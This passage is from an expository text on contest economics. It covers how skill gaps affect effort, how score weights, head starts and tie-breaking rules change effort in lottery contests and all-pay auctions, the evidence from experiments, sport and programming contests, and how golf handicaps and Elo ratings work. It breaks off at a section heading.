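Rivals, as well as stars, choose which events to enter, and this can also distort measured effort. Bilen and Matros cite research by Archak, who found that programmers on the contest platform Topcoder tended to avoid competing against superstars. Those who still enter may be unusually confident, and their scores don't measure the effort of those who stayed away. This is less of a problem in elite chess, where organisers invite 10 to 12 players and often pay them to appear. However, some of the tournaments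 without the world champion select the next challenger, so the players are competing for a different prize, which can affect the comparison.

A tennis underdog who loses 6–1, 6–1 may have given up or may just have been outclassed. Sunde's *Heterogeneity and Performance in Tournaments* (2009) uses a simple model of behaviour to predict how match results should look if a skill gap changes players' incentives. Results from professional tournaments supported an effect through incentives as well as ability. A tennis match has only two contestants and one winner, so it fits the two-person models better than a golf tournament does. But Sunde's conclusion about effort depends on the behavioural model that links effort to the score.

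### Laboratory contests

In a typical laboratory contest, participants receive some money and decide how much of it to spend on trying to win a prize. The experimenter sees exactly what each person spends, so risk-taking and nerves do not distort the measure of effort. The experimenter also assigns the advantage, so stronger entrants do not differ from weaker ones in other ways.

Fallucchi and co-authors (2021) found that total effort rose when participants had unequal ability, but not when they had unequal budgets or valued the prize differently. The rise contradicts the two-person lottery contest, in which an ability gap lowers both entrants' effort. The different results for ability and prize value also conflict with Chowdhury and colleagues' statement that the two are equivalent for people who care only about their average winnings. Actual participants may also enjoy winning, for instance,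 or dislike having an advantage they did not earn.

March and Sahm (2017) found clearer evidence of discouragement, but only among weaker players. They found much less evidence for the standard prediction that stronger players also ease off.

Such experiments are hard to interpret partly because entrants in a lottery contest lose little by getting their effort slightly wrong. In the earlier example with prize values of 100 and 50, a strong entrant who keeps giving 25 instead of cutting back to 22.2 loses only about 0.2 in expected payoff. A weak entrant who gives 12.5 instead of 11.1 loses less than 0.1. With so little at stake, a taste for winning or a dislike of risk could easily affect effort more than the predicted adjustment does. Babington and colleagues mention an experiment by Millner and Pratt in which more risk-averse participants put in less effort.

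Participants in laboratory contests also spend money an experimenter has just given them, which is different from training for years or working through the night. Laboratory results are therefore better evidence about how people respond to a contest's rules than about how much effort a real expert or novice would make.

### Rivalry among programmers

Topcoder's regular programming contests test real skill, and the platform randomly assigns programmers to rooms of about 18 for each contest. In each room, they solve three problems against the clock and compete to finish first. Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2026), in *When Rivalry Backfires*, used records from 2002 to 2019 for 16,846 programmers in the platform's upper division.

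Grad and colleagues studied rivalry, which is different from a skill gap. Two people are rivals if their shared history makes them care more about beating each other. The researchers measured this by how often two programmers had met in the previous year, how often their scores had been within eight points, and how many weeks they had spent close together on the leaderboard. By this measure, two evenly matched regulars may be strong rivals, while a novice and a champion who have never met have no rivalry.

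On average, programmers scored 4.3 points more when the rivalry in their room was one standard deviation higher, compared with a mean score of about 215. The effect depended on skill:

| Programmer's skill | Change in points from one standard deviation more rivalry |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | +5.5 |
| Average | +1.9 |
| One standard deviation below average | −1.6 |

Rivalry therefore helped skilled programmers and slightly harmed less skilled ones. Even the less skilled had ratings high enough for the upper division, so the result may not apply to beginners. Programmers at risk of dropping to a lower status level also did worse among rivals.

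Grad and colleagues explain the pattern by what people focus on. In their account, rivalry draws attention to winning, which suits skilled people, who tend to think about what they can gain, but not less skilled people, who tend to concentrate on avoiding failure. But contest records do not show what anyone was thinking, and the scores have other possible explanations. A correct solution earns more points the sooner a programmer submits it, and an incorrect one earns nothing. Rivals might make people hurry, which would raise experts' scores but lead weaker programmers to make more mistakes.

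In the same data, programmers scored 20 points less when the strongest other person in their room was one standard deviation more skilled. Grad and colleagues take this as a sign that a very strong competitor is demotivating. But their model compares people within the same room, and everyone in a room faces the same strongest opponent except the strongest programmer, who faces the runner-up. The estimate therefore depends on how the best person in each room performs relative to everyone else. If top programmers outscore the others by more than the model's linear adjustment for skill predicts, the same result could appear even if nobody was discouraged.

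### Which predictions held

The best-supported prediction is that weaker entrants reduce their effort against a stronger opponent. March and Sahm observed this directly, and Sunde's tennis results are consistent with an effect on incentives. Evidence from larger contests is much less settled. Woods may have made the best golfers play worse, but comparable stars in women's golf and skiing had no clear effect on their closest rivals.

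The standard account also predicts that the stronger entrant relaxes, but researchers have tested this less. The golf, skiing and chess studies exclude the superstar's own results when estimating the effect on everyone else, so they cannot show whether Woods or Karpov eased off against weaker opponents. In the laboratory, March and Sahm found no clear fall in effort among stronger players. Fallucchi and co-authors found in their experiment that, contrary to prediction, an ability gap did not lower total effort in a two-person contest, and that not all sources of inequality had the same effect.

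Models of large contests predict that an extra rival will discourage most entrants but make the few strongest try harder, and Boudreau and colleagues found this among programmers. If Brown's estimates are right, the pattern in golf was different, since the top players reacted most to Woods. The prize structure plausibly explains the difference. About half the field in a PGA tournament wins money, and the winner takes 18% of the total. When Woods enters, a golfer hoping to finish 50th drops at most one place and loses very little money, but a golfer with a real chance of winning becomes much less likely to get the largest prize.

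## Handicaps in theory: score weights and head starts

An organiser who cannot choose the entrants can still change how each entrant's performance counts. A score weight multiplies an entrant's effort or score, and a head start adds a fixed amount to it. Governments use score weights when they give small firms a percentage preference in bidding for public contracts. The University of Michigan used a head start when it added 20 points, on a scale of 150, to the scores of minority applicants. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2018) gives both examples and compares how much total effort the two kinds of handicap can produce. Which kind can produce more depends on how reliably the highest score wins.

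### Score weights for two entrants

Take again a strong entrant who values the prize at 100 and a weak one who values it at 50. In a lottery contest without handicaps they give 22.2 and 11.1. Now suppose the organiser multiplies the weak entrant's effort by w, so that the strong entrant wins with probability e₁/(e₁ + we₂). One more unit of effort adds 100 × we₂/(e₁ + we₂)² to the strong entrant's expected winnings and 50 × we₁/(e₁ + we₂)² to the weak entrant's. Both amounts equal the cost of 1 only if e₁ is twice e₂, whatever the weight. The weight therefore changes how close the scores are but not the ratio of the efforts behind them. Solving for the efforts gives

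total effort = 300w/(2 + w)²

| Weight on the weak entrant's effort | Strong entrant's chance, lottery contest | Total effort, lottery contest | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no handicap) | 67% | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 1.5 | 57% | 36.7 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 37.5 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 40% | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 33% | 33.3 | 37.5 |

A weight of 2 is best because it exactly offsets the difference in prize values. The strong entrant gives 25 and the weak one 12.5, which is what each would give against an equal. A weight of 4 overcorrects, making the contest as lopsided as it was without a handicap, but with the weak entrant as the favourite.

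The same weight doubles total effort in the all-pay auction. The weak entrant can now reach a score of 100 by giving 50, so an effort of 50 no longer guarantees the strong entrant a win. In the new equilibrium, each entrant picks a score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. If the strong entrant gives x, it wins with probability x/100, a chance worth x. If the weak entrant gives y, it scores 2y and wins with probability y/50, a chance worth y. Neither can do better than break even. The average efforts are 50 and 25, for a total of 75.

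A simple piece of accounting explains why the gains differ so much. Each entrant's net gain is their expected winnings minus their effort, so

total effort = average value of the prize to its winner − entrants' combined net gains

In the all-pay auction without handicaps, the strong entrant wins three times in four, so the prize is worth 87.5 on average to whoever wins it. The strong entrant keeps 50 of this as a net gain, and the other 37.5 is spent on effort. The weight of 2 removes that net gain. It also raises the weak entrant's chance of winning to half, which lowers the average value of the prize to 75, all of which is spent on effort. In the lottery contest, the entrants don't have to compete away all their gains because the outcome depends partly on luck. Even with the best weight, they keep 37.5 between them.

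### Head starts for two entrants

A head start in the all-pay auction can remove the strong entrant's net gain without making them win less often. Suppose the organiser adds 50 to the weak entrant's score. The strong entrant must now exert an effort above 50 to beat a rival who makes no effort, and will never go above 100. Franke and colleagues report the equilibrium that Li and Yu worked out in 2012, in which the strong entrant picks an effort between 50 and 100, with every value equally likely. The weak entrant makes no effort half the time and otherwise picks an effort between 0 and 50.

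To check this, consider a strong entrant who gives x. They win if the weak entrant's effort is below x − 50, which has probability

½ + ½ × (x − 50)/50 = x/100

That chance is worth x, so the strong entrant breaks even. A weak entrant who gives y wins if the strong entrant's effort is below 50 + y. This happens with probability y/50, so the chance is worth y and the weak entrant breaks even too. The strong entrant's effort averages 75 and the weak entrant's averages 12.5, for a total of 87.5.

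The weak entrant behaves exactly as they did without a handicap. The strong entrant adds 50 to every effort, which cancels the head start, and still wins three times in four. The prize's average value to its winner therefore stays at 87.5, and all of the strong entrant's former net gain goes into effort.

In the lottery contest, the same kind of help mostly replaces effort. Suppose the weak entrant gets a head start of 5. Their best score against a strong entrant who gives 22.2 is still 11.1, but they can now reach it with an effort of 6.1. The strong entrant faces the same opposing score as before, so they have no reason to change their effort. Total effort falls by the size of the head start, from 33.3 to 28.3. Once the head start reaches 11.1, the weak entrant stops making any effort. The strong entrant then competes against the head start alone and gives at most 25, still less than the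 original 33.3.

Head starts can raise total effort in a lottery contest if the skill gap is large enough. If the strong entrant values the prize at 100 and the weak one at 20, their efforts total 16.7 without a handicap. A head start of 25 makes the weak entrant give up, but the strong one responds as they would to a serious rival and exerts 25. Franke and colleagues show that a head start can raise total effort only if one entrant values the prize at least three times as much as anyone else does.

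Even then, a score weight does better than a head start. With a weight of 5, the weak entrant earns the same score of 25 with an effort of 5. The strong entrant still faces a score of 25 and exerts an effort of 25, so total effort is 30. Franke and colleagues prove that an organiser can always replace head starts in a lottery contest in this way. *On the optimal design of biased contests* (Fu and Wu, 2020) extends the result to a broader class of contests decided partly by luck, and to any organiser who benefits from more effort.

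Head starts can work well even when luck matters, if skill itself acts like a fixed bonus, as it does in the rank-order tournament. In the earlier example, Vera's skill is worth 100 extra tests, so a head start of 100 for Paul removes the gap and raises the number of tests each of them writes from about 132 to about 169. They write more because the head start makes close scores more likely, and extra effort is more likely to decide the winner when scores are close. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), a field study, found that a head start improved the weaker side's performance with no detectable drop in the stronger side's.

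### Breaking ties for the weaker entrant

If a contest can end in a draw, the tie-breaking rule can also serve as a handicap. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (Goel and Goyal, 2023) studies two-person contests in which ties become more likely as efforts get closer. In the main types of contest it examines, both entrants work hardest when the organiser promises to award every tie to the weaker one.

In one of their models, an entrant who gives e₁ against a rival's e₂ wins outright with probability e₁/(e₁ + ke₂), where a larger k makes ties more common. With k = 2 and prize values of 100 and 50, the results are:

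| Who wins a tie | Strong entrant's effort | Weak entrant's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak entrant | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 20.5 | 10.3 | 30.8 |
| Strong entrant | 16.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |

The first row matches the lottery contest with a score weight of 2 because, if the weak entrant wins all ties, the strong one wins with probability e₁/(e₁ + 2e₂), which is the weighted formula. When the strong entrant is ahead, working harder turns possible ties into wins, and this matters most if ties count as losses. The weak entrant has more reason to catch up, because a draw is as good as a win.

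Until 2016, weightlifting broke ties in favour of the lighter athlete. In boxing, the champion usually keeps the title after a draw. Under this model, that convention should lower both boxers' effort if the champion is the stronger fighter.

### Giving the same entrant a head start and a lower weight

In the all-pay auction, an organiser can get even more effort by combining both kinds of handicap. Suppose the weak entrant gets a head start of 80, but each unit of their effort adds only 0.4 to their score. An effort of 50 then brings their score to 100. The strong entrant picks an effort between 80 and 100, averaging 90. The weak entrant makes no effort 80% of the time and averages 5 overall. Total effort therefore averages 95. Franke and colleagues show that the organiser can get as close as they like to 100, the full value of the prize to the strong entrant.

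At that limit there is hardly a contest left. The weak entrant's head start works like a reserve price in an auction, and the organiser in effect offers the strong entrant the prize for an effort of 100. This produces the most total effort, but it makes little sense if the organiser wants real competition or work from several people.

*Favoritism in Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2008) gives another reason to combine score weights and head starts, in a two-person all-pay auction where each entrant knows only their own value for the prize. Its motivating example is a Canadian research council that based 60% of an applicant's score on past research and 40% on the proposed project. For new scholars, the council used either these proportions or the reverse, whichever gave the higher score. A strong record thus gave an established scholar a head start, but an improvement in their proposal could earn fewer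 points than the same improvement in a newcomer's.

Suppose the prize is worth anywhere from 0 to 100 to the strong entrant and from 0 to 50 to the weak one, with every value in each range equally likely. Without handicaps, a weak entrant with a value of 45 works as hard as a strong one with a value of 81, while a weak entrant with a value of 10 works only as hard as a strong one with a value of 4. According to standard auction theory, total effort would be highest if a weak entrant beat every strong one whose value was at most 25 higher. The two weak entrants would then beat strong ones with values up to 70 and 35, instead of 81 and 4. To maximize total effort, weak entrants who value the prize highly should therefore win less often than they do without handicaps, and those who value it less should win more often.

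A higher weight on the weak entrant's effort reduces one of these problems and worsens the other. A head start mainly helps weak entrants with low values, because strong entrants with low values no longer find it worthwhile to compete. A lower weight on the weak entrant's effort can then stop weak entrants with high values from winning too often. Kirkegaard finds that combining a head start with a lower weight is best when values are evenly spread and the skill gap is large enough. If the strong entrant's value can be up to 100 and the weak entrant's up to 50, the gap is too small, and the organiser should still weight the weak entrant's effort up slightly. If the weak entrant's value can only be up to 25, a lower weight raises total effort.

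Kirkegaard suggests that the council's rules could encourage better proposals if new scholars wanted a grant much more than established ones did. In the model, the established scholar would then be the weak entrant, despite having the better record.

### Three or more entrants

In a lottery contest with two entrants, the weights that maximize effort give both an equal chance of winning. *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2013) solves the problem for any number of entrants and shows that with more than two, equal chances are generally not best.

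Fu and Wu offer a simple way to see why. If an entrant with prize value v gives effort e and wins with probability p, one more unit of effort raises that probability by p(1 − p)/e. In equilibrium the extra chance is worth exactly what it costs, so

e = p(1 − p)v

This holds whatever the score weights are, so the organiser can first choose each entrant's chance of winning and then find weights that produce those chances. With two entrants, p(1 − p) is highest for both when each wins half the time. Three entrants can't all win half the time, so the organiser has to decide who should win more often.

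With prize values of 100, 50 and 50, the choices look like this:

| Weight on each weak entrant's effort | Chances of winning | Strong entrant's effort | Each weak entrant's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no handicap) | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| 1.71 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 24.0 | 10.5 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

If all three entrants have an equal chance of winning, moving one percentage point from a weak entrant to the strong one raises the strong entrant's effort by about 0.33 and lowers the weak one's by only 0.17. Such moves stop raising total effort when the strong entrant's chance reaches 0.4 and the weak entrants' chances fall to 0.3 each. Total effort is then 45, only 0.6 more than with equal chances, so in this example complete levelling achieves most of the benefit of handicapping.

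In the general solution, total effort under the best weights is

¼ × [(v₁ + … + vₖ) − (k − 2)²/(1/v₁ + … + 1/vₖ)]

where k is the number of entrants who make an effort. Whenever at least three people are available, k is at least three, as Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2009) showed in an earlier version of the work, *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games*. The relation between effort and chances explains this too. If two entrants each win half the time, taking a tiny chance of winning from them hardly lowers their effort, because p(1 − p) is flat at its peak. A third entrant who gets that chance will start to work.

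For example, suppose a novice who values the prize at 10 joins the original pair. Without handicaps the novice stays out, and total effort remains 33.3. The best rule multiplies the middle entrant's effort by 1.87 and the novice's by 6.09. The three then win 46%, 42% and 12% of the time. Total effort is 38.1, compared with 37.5 if the organiser had weighted only the original two. The novice contributes 1.0 of the 38.1. Including the novice therefore does little for an organiser interested in total effort, but one who wants a wide range of results may care more that a third person is taking part.

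The best weights can exclude some entrants. In the field whose entrants value the prize at 100, 50 and 50, the organiser should give a fourth entrant a chance of winning only if they value it at more than 20. Fu and Wu prove that, for a broad set of aims, an organiser who uses the weights to exclude anyone from such a contest should exclude the weakest first.

### Comparing lottery contests and all-pay auctions

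In the all-pay auction, the best weights have the opposite effect on participation. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2012) shows that only the two strongest entrants compete, on equal terms, and that total effort equals the average of the values they place on the prize. The organiser also has no reason to bar the strongest entrant, though they might have one without weights.

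Head starts can make it worthwhile to pair the strongest entrant with the weakest. Suppose three entrants value the prize at 100, 50 and 10. An organiser could shut out the middle entrant by giving the other two large head starts, with the novice's 90 larger than the strong entrant's. The strong entrant would then exert effort of between 90 and 100, and total effort would average 95.5, more than the 87.5 from pairing the strongest two. The novice is useful only because a weaker opponent allows a larger head start. With some other sets of entrants, head starts that keep three people active do better than any that keep two, and there was still no general formula for the best head starts when Franke and colleagues published in 2018.

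Their results nevertheless rank the main options for any skill gap. The table gives total effort for two fields:

| Contest and handicap | Values 100 and 50 | Values 100, 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, no handicap | 33.3 | 40 |
| Lottery contest, best head starts | 33.3 | 40 |
| Lottery contest, best weights | 37.5 | 45 |
| All-pay auction, no handicap | 37.5 | at most 37.5 |
| All-pay auction, best weights | 75 | 75 |
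| All-pay auction, best head starts | 87.5 | at least 87.5 |
| All-pay auction, both together | 100 | 100 |

Without handicaps, the lottery contest produces more effort than the all-pay auction in the three-person field, but with the best handicaps the all-pay auction always produces more. An organiser who can handicap well should therefore also try to reduce the role of luck, for instance by judging more carefully.

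This advice assumes that people will enter. The extra effort reduces entrants' net gains, which are zero or close to zero under the best handicaps in an all-pay auction. Even a small entry fee or a day of preparation could then keep people away. Entrants in a lottery contest keep a substantial gain, so they have more reason to take part.

### When the best rule favours the strong

The examples so far with a single contest and known prize values have mostly helped weaker entrants. Fu and Wu show that total effort can be highest when the organiser does the reverse. They consider ten entrants with prize values of 2.9, 2.8 and so on down to 2.0, in Tullock contests with different values of r, where a lower r leaves more to luck. These are the best weights, with the strongest entrant's set to 1:

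| r | Strongest entrant | Seventh strongest | Weakest entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

When r is 1, the best rule gives weaker entrants more help. When r is 0.9, it gives the seventh strongest entrant the most help. When r is 0.4, it favours the strongest and counts the weakest entrant's work at about a quarter of its value.

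The organiser's ideal chances of winning are the same in all three rows, with the strongest entrant winning 16.7% of the time and the weakest 1.7%. When r is low, luck pulls everyone towards a 10% chance, so the strong win less often than the organiser would like and the weights have to raise their chances. A handicap against the strong can therefore make a very noisy contest too level.

The desired chances of winning can also change. Fu and Wu construct cases in which a better chance of winning does less to motivate people who value the prize highly. In one of them, the strongest of the ten entrants should win least often, at 9.2%, and the weakest most often, at 11.0%. In another, the fourth strongest should win most often. These cases rely on specially built formulas, so they mainly show that there is no general rule for whom to favour. The results for different values of r are more useful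 in practice because Tullock contests are a standard model.

### Contests with several parts

Some contests compare entrants on several tasks or criteria and award the prize on the overall record. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two entrants who compete in several Tullock contests at once. The organiser decides how the prize depends on the number of wins. If the organiser may treat the entrants differently, the best rule gives the weaker one a head start in wins, although the best head start may be zero.

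Suppose a contest has seven tasks and the strong entrant wins each one 65% of the time. Under simple majority rule, a task decides the prize only if the strong entrant wins exactly three of the other six, which happens 24% of the time. If the organiser instead requires five wins from the strong entrant and only three from the weak one, a task is decisive when the strong entrant wins exactly four of the other six, which happens 33% of the time. Effort is proportional to the chance that a task decides the prize, so this head start raises total effort by about 39%.

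This is consistent with the finding that head starts replace effort in a single lottery contest, where the weak entrant can reach the same score with less work. Here, each task is still a contest of effort alone, and the head start only changes how many tasks an entrant must win to get the prize.

If the organiser must apply the same rule to both entrants, the best rule may split the prize after a close result. For example, when the strong entrant wins each task 70% of the time, the best rule awards the whole prize only to an entrant who wins at least five of the seven tasks. The weaker entrant can therefore gain part of the prize by losing narrowly. This rule produces only 59% as much effort as the best head start.

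Large gains of this kind require very unequal entrants. To guarantee a unique equilibrium in which nobody randomises, Fan and colleagues limit r to at most one seventh when there are seven tasks. Effort then has so little influence on each task that for one entrant to win 65% of them, their rival's costs must be about 76 times as high. With an odd number of tasks, the model implies that simple majority rule, which treats both entrants alike, produces the most effort if costs differ by a factor of less than about 7.4, a range that covers ordinary skill gaps.

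### When only the best effort counts

An organiser who wants the best single result may need different handicaps. The choice of handicap also depends on whether the organiser can use the best work regardless of who wins, or only the winner's. For instance, a software company can keep every set of tests it receives, but a firm choosing a new chief executive benefits from only one candidate's preparation.

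| Contest and handicap, values 100 and 50 | Total effort | Highest effort | Winner's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, no handicap | 33.3 | 22.2 | 18.5 |
| Lottery contest, weight of 1.46 | 36.6 | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| Lottery contest, weight of 2 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| All-pay auction, no handicap | 37.5 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| All-pay auction, weight of 2 | 75.0 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| All-pay auction, head start of 50 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 66.7 |

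In the lottery contest, a weight of 2 gives the highest single effort because the strong entrant works hardest at that weight. But the weak entrant, who does half as much work, then wins half the time. An organiser who can use only the winner's work does better with a weight of about 1.46, at which the strong entrant wins 58% of the time.

Fu and Wu prove that this pattern is general. To maximise the winner's expected effort in this kind of contest, the organiser should set weights so that only the two strongest entrants compete and the stronger of them wins more often. Including weaker entrants lowers the winner's expected effort because they sometimes win with less effort. An organiser who wants to maximise total effort should instead keep at least three entrants active and let nobody win more than half the time.

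In the all-pay auction, the head start of 50 does better than the weight of 2 on all three measures. It forces the strong entrant to bid at least 50 every time, and the weak entrant never bids more than 50.

### What the organiser must know

To choose the right handicap, an organiser needs to know how skilled each entrant is and how much luck affects the result. With two entrants in a lottery contest, the best weight for each depends only on how much that entrant values the prize. With three or more, it depends on everyone's values, as Franke and colleagues note. When a second entrant with a value of 50 joined the original pair, the best weight for the first entrant with that value fell from 2 to 1.71. If prize values are private, the organiser doesn't need the exact values but, in Kirkegaard's model, still needs to know how likely each value is for each entrant.

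Some handicaps tolerate mistakes better than others. With values of 100 and 50, any weight between 1 and 4 produces more total effort than no handicap, in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction. A head start in the all-pay auction offers more but is riskier:

| Head start | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 |
| 25 | 62.5 |
| 50 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 72.0 |
| 80 | 38.0 |
| 100 | 0 |

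Each additional unit of head start adds a unit of total effort, up to a head start of 50. Beyond that, the strong entrant sometimes gives up, and total effort falls faster than it rose. If the organiser sets a head start of 50 but the strong entrant values the prize at only 75, total effort is 35.4, less than the 41.7 with no handicap. With an 80-point head start and a weight of 0.4, neither entrant would make any effort in this case, because the strong entrant could not profitably reach a score of 80. An organiser who is unsure about the skill gap should therefore choose a smaller head start than the formula suggests, or use a score weight.

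Organisers also rarely observe effort directly. Yu (2026) points out in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that organisers usually award prizes based on noisy signals of performance, which makes it hard to interpret a handicap as an adjustment to effort. If a programmer's score is partly luck, doubling the score also doubles the luck. The models also assume that entrants cannot influence the organiser's estimate of their skill, but anyone who expects a handicap has a reason to look weaker than they are.

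## Handicaps in practice: results, ratings and manipulation

In theory, a handicap that roughly offsets the skill gap makes both sides work harder. Most trials have found that it helps the weaker side, and few have found that the stronger side clearly tries less hard. Outside the laboratory, organisers have to estimate skill from past results, and entrants can make those results worse on purpose.

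### Experiments with handicaps

*Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action* (Schotter and Weigelt, 1992) reports on laboratory rank-order tournaments. Participants chose how much effort to buy instead of doing real work, and some had to pay more for it than others. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, a head start for the disadvantaged participants raised total effort only when the cost gap was severe. Without help, people facing such a large gap tended to drop out.

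This result surprised the experimenters, whose model predicted that a head start would lower effort. Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2009), in *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*, explain that the model had considered only large head starts. Suppose the prize is worth 100, luck raises or lowers each score by up to 10 points, and an effort of e costs the stronger side e²/2 and the weaker side e². With no head start, total effort is 6.7. A head start of 2.5 gives both sides an equal chance of winning and raises total effort to 7.5, but a head start of 5 lowers it to 6.4.

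To test handicaps on real work, Calsamiglia and colleagues paired 337 children aged 10 to 13 from two private schools in Barcelona, one of which taught sudoku in mathematics lessons. The children in each pair competed for 30 minutes at solving small sudoku puzzles, and the winner received a €7 shopping voucher. Some of the untrained children got a head start of 8 or 20 puzzles, while others got a bonus proportional to the number they solved. The table covers the children who knew about the difference in training, and the share of winners is calculated over all possible pairings.

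| Help for untrained children | Average solved, trained | Average solved, untrained | Untrained winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 22.9 | 24% |
| 8 extra puzzles | 37.8 | 22.6 | 32% |
| 20 extra puzzles | 35.7 | 27.0 | 72% |
| 1 extra for every 2 solved | 35.5 | 24.3 | 46% |
| 1 extra for every 1 solved | 37.5 | 22.1 | 58% |

The handicaps clearly changed who won, but most of the differences in puzzles solved were small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for practice scores and school grades, the researchers found gains among the better untrained children and, less certainly, among the weaker trained ones. These were the children whose chances of winning the handicaps changed most. Winners solved slightly fewer puzzles with handicaps, averaging 36.5 compared with 37.8 without. In the version published in 2013, Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel again reported no significant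 loss of performance in either group.

The 20-puzzle head start was too large because it made the untrained children strong favourites. In the model, overcorrecting reduces the benefit, yet the untrained children who received this head start solved more puzzles than any other untrained group. Perhaps most children were already working about as fast as they could, in which case the experiment could not show much about incentives.

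*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* reports an auction experiment by Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech in which favouring weaker bidders made them less discouraged, but stronger bidders became less aggressive, which offset the benefit.

### Evidence from sport and public contracts

Some amateur golf tournaments rank players by the number of strokes they take, while others first subtract a handicap based on each player's past scores. Franke's *The incentive effects of levelling the playing field* (2012) compared the same golfers' performance in both kinds of tournament and found that they played significantly better when handicaps counted. This avoids comparing different golfers, but the tournaments may differ in other ways, such as how seriously people take them.

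In a swimming relay, later swimmers start with a lead or deficit left by their teammates. *‘Having the Lead’ vs. ‘Lagging Behind’* (Zegners, Steinmayr and Stracke, 2018) treats these as head starts of different sizes and concludes that a head start of the right size can restore the effort that a skill gap would otherwise discourage.

*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* provides the most detailed field evidence, from 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. The player who throws first in a game has a small head start, because they have always had at least as many throws as their opponent. Players decide who begins the match by each throwing one dart at the centre of the board. Better players win this more often, so the researchers adjusted for skill.

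When the weaker player went first, their three-dart average rose by 0.69 points, from a typical level of about 98. The stronger player's average fell by 0.23, with a margin of error of about 0.55 either way, so there may have been no real drop, or one as large as the weaker player's gain. The stronger player's chance of winning the match fell by 7.5 percentage points.

In the same data, a wider skill gap made the weaker player score worse and the stronger player score slightly better, which casts doubt on the idea that strong players relax against weak opponents. An organiser who wants the best single performance may therefore have less reason to even up a contest than one who wants a high combined score.

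These studies mostly observe people who have already entered, but a handicap can also change who enters. California subtracts 5% from small firms' bids when it compares offers for road-building contracts. Calsamiglia and colleagues cite two studies, by Krasnokutskaya and Seim and by Marion, which found that such preferences raised the government's costs by distorting large, low-cost firms' decisions about whether to bid.

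### Estimating skill in golf

Golf's governing bodies, the USGA in the United States and The R&A in most other countries, jointly run the World Handicap System. As the USGA points out, someone who takes 80 strokes on a hard course may have played better than someone who takes 77 on an easier one. The system therefore converts each score into a Score Differential:

(113 / Slope Rating) × (adjusted score − Course Rating − adjustment for the day's conditions)

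The Course Rating is the score expected of an expert. The Slope Rating measures how much harder the course is for ordinary golfers than for experts, with 113 as the standard value. The adjusted score limits the effect of any one very bad hole. Suppose a golfer scores 95 in normal conditions on a course with a Course Rating of 71.5 and a Slope Rating of 125. The differential is 113/125 × (95 − 71.5), or 21.2.

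Under the USGA and The R&A's *Rules of Handicapping* (2024), a golfer's Handicap Index is the average of the best 8 of their last 20 differentials. Suppose this golfer's index is 18.0 and the course's par, or target score, is 72. The index then converts to 18.0 × 125/113 + (71.5 − 72), or 19.4 strokes. Individual competitions normally allow 95% of that, which rounds to 18 strokes, so the score of 95 counts as 77.

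Newcomers can get an index after three full rounds, equal to their best differential minus 2. The system uses the full formula once they have played 20 rounds, or about five months of weekly play. If a golfer's differentials have a standard deviation of 3 strokes, the three-round index varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 strokes, compared with about 0.8 for the full index. The three-round index is also nearly 2 strokes lower on average, so newcomers usually receive fewer handicap strokes than they will later.

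Averaging only the best rounds favours steady golfers in one-to-one matches. Suppose two golfers both have an average differential of 20, with standard deviations of 3 and 5 strokes. Their indexes will be about 17.2 and 15.4, so the erratic golfer gets almost 2 fewer strokes despite being equally good on average. Better golfers tend to be steadier. Scientific American's *Held Back by a Golf Handicap?* reports that the statistician Lawrence Kupper and colleagues found that an older version of the American system favoured the better player.

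In a large field, erratic golfers have an advantage because winning takes an unusually good round. According to the USGA's *Score Frequency/Probability Table*, a golfer with an index between 10 and 15 has a 1 in 391 chance of beating it by at least 7 strokes, compared with 1 in 111 for a golfer with an index between 25 and 30. A handicap that favours the stronger player in a match can therefore favour weaker players in a tournament.

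### Elo ratings

Chess uses ratings devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1700. The winner's expected score, E, was 0.24, so with K = 20 the winner gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, and reaches 1515. A loss would have lowered the player's rating by only about 5 points.

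Elo's formula for the odds of winning has the same form as the one for a lottery contest. A 200-point advantage gives the stronger player odds of about 3.2 to 1, as if that player were 3.2 times as able as the other. If both wanted the prize equally, multiplying the weaker player's score by 3.2 would level a lottery contest between them.

The International Chess Federation gives newcomers a rating once they have played at least five games against rated opponents. It then uses K = 40 until they have played 30 games, and K = 20 for most adults after that. A higher K corrects rating errors faster. If a newcomer's first rating is 200 points too low and they play opponents of their own true strength, the gap will on average shrink to about 100 points after a dozen games and about 36 after 30. But a higher K also makes ratings respond more to luck. If opponents are evenly matched and never draw,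 luck alone makes ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 60 points when K is 40 and about 42 when K is 20.

### When losing pays

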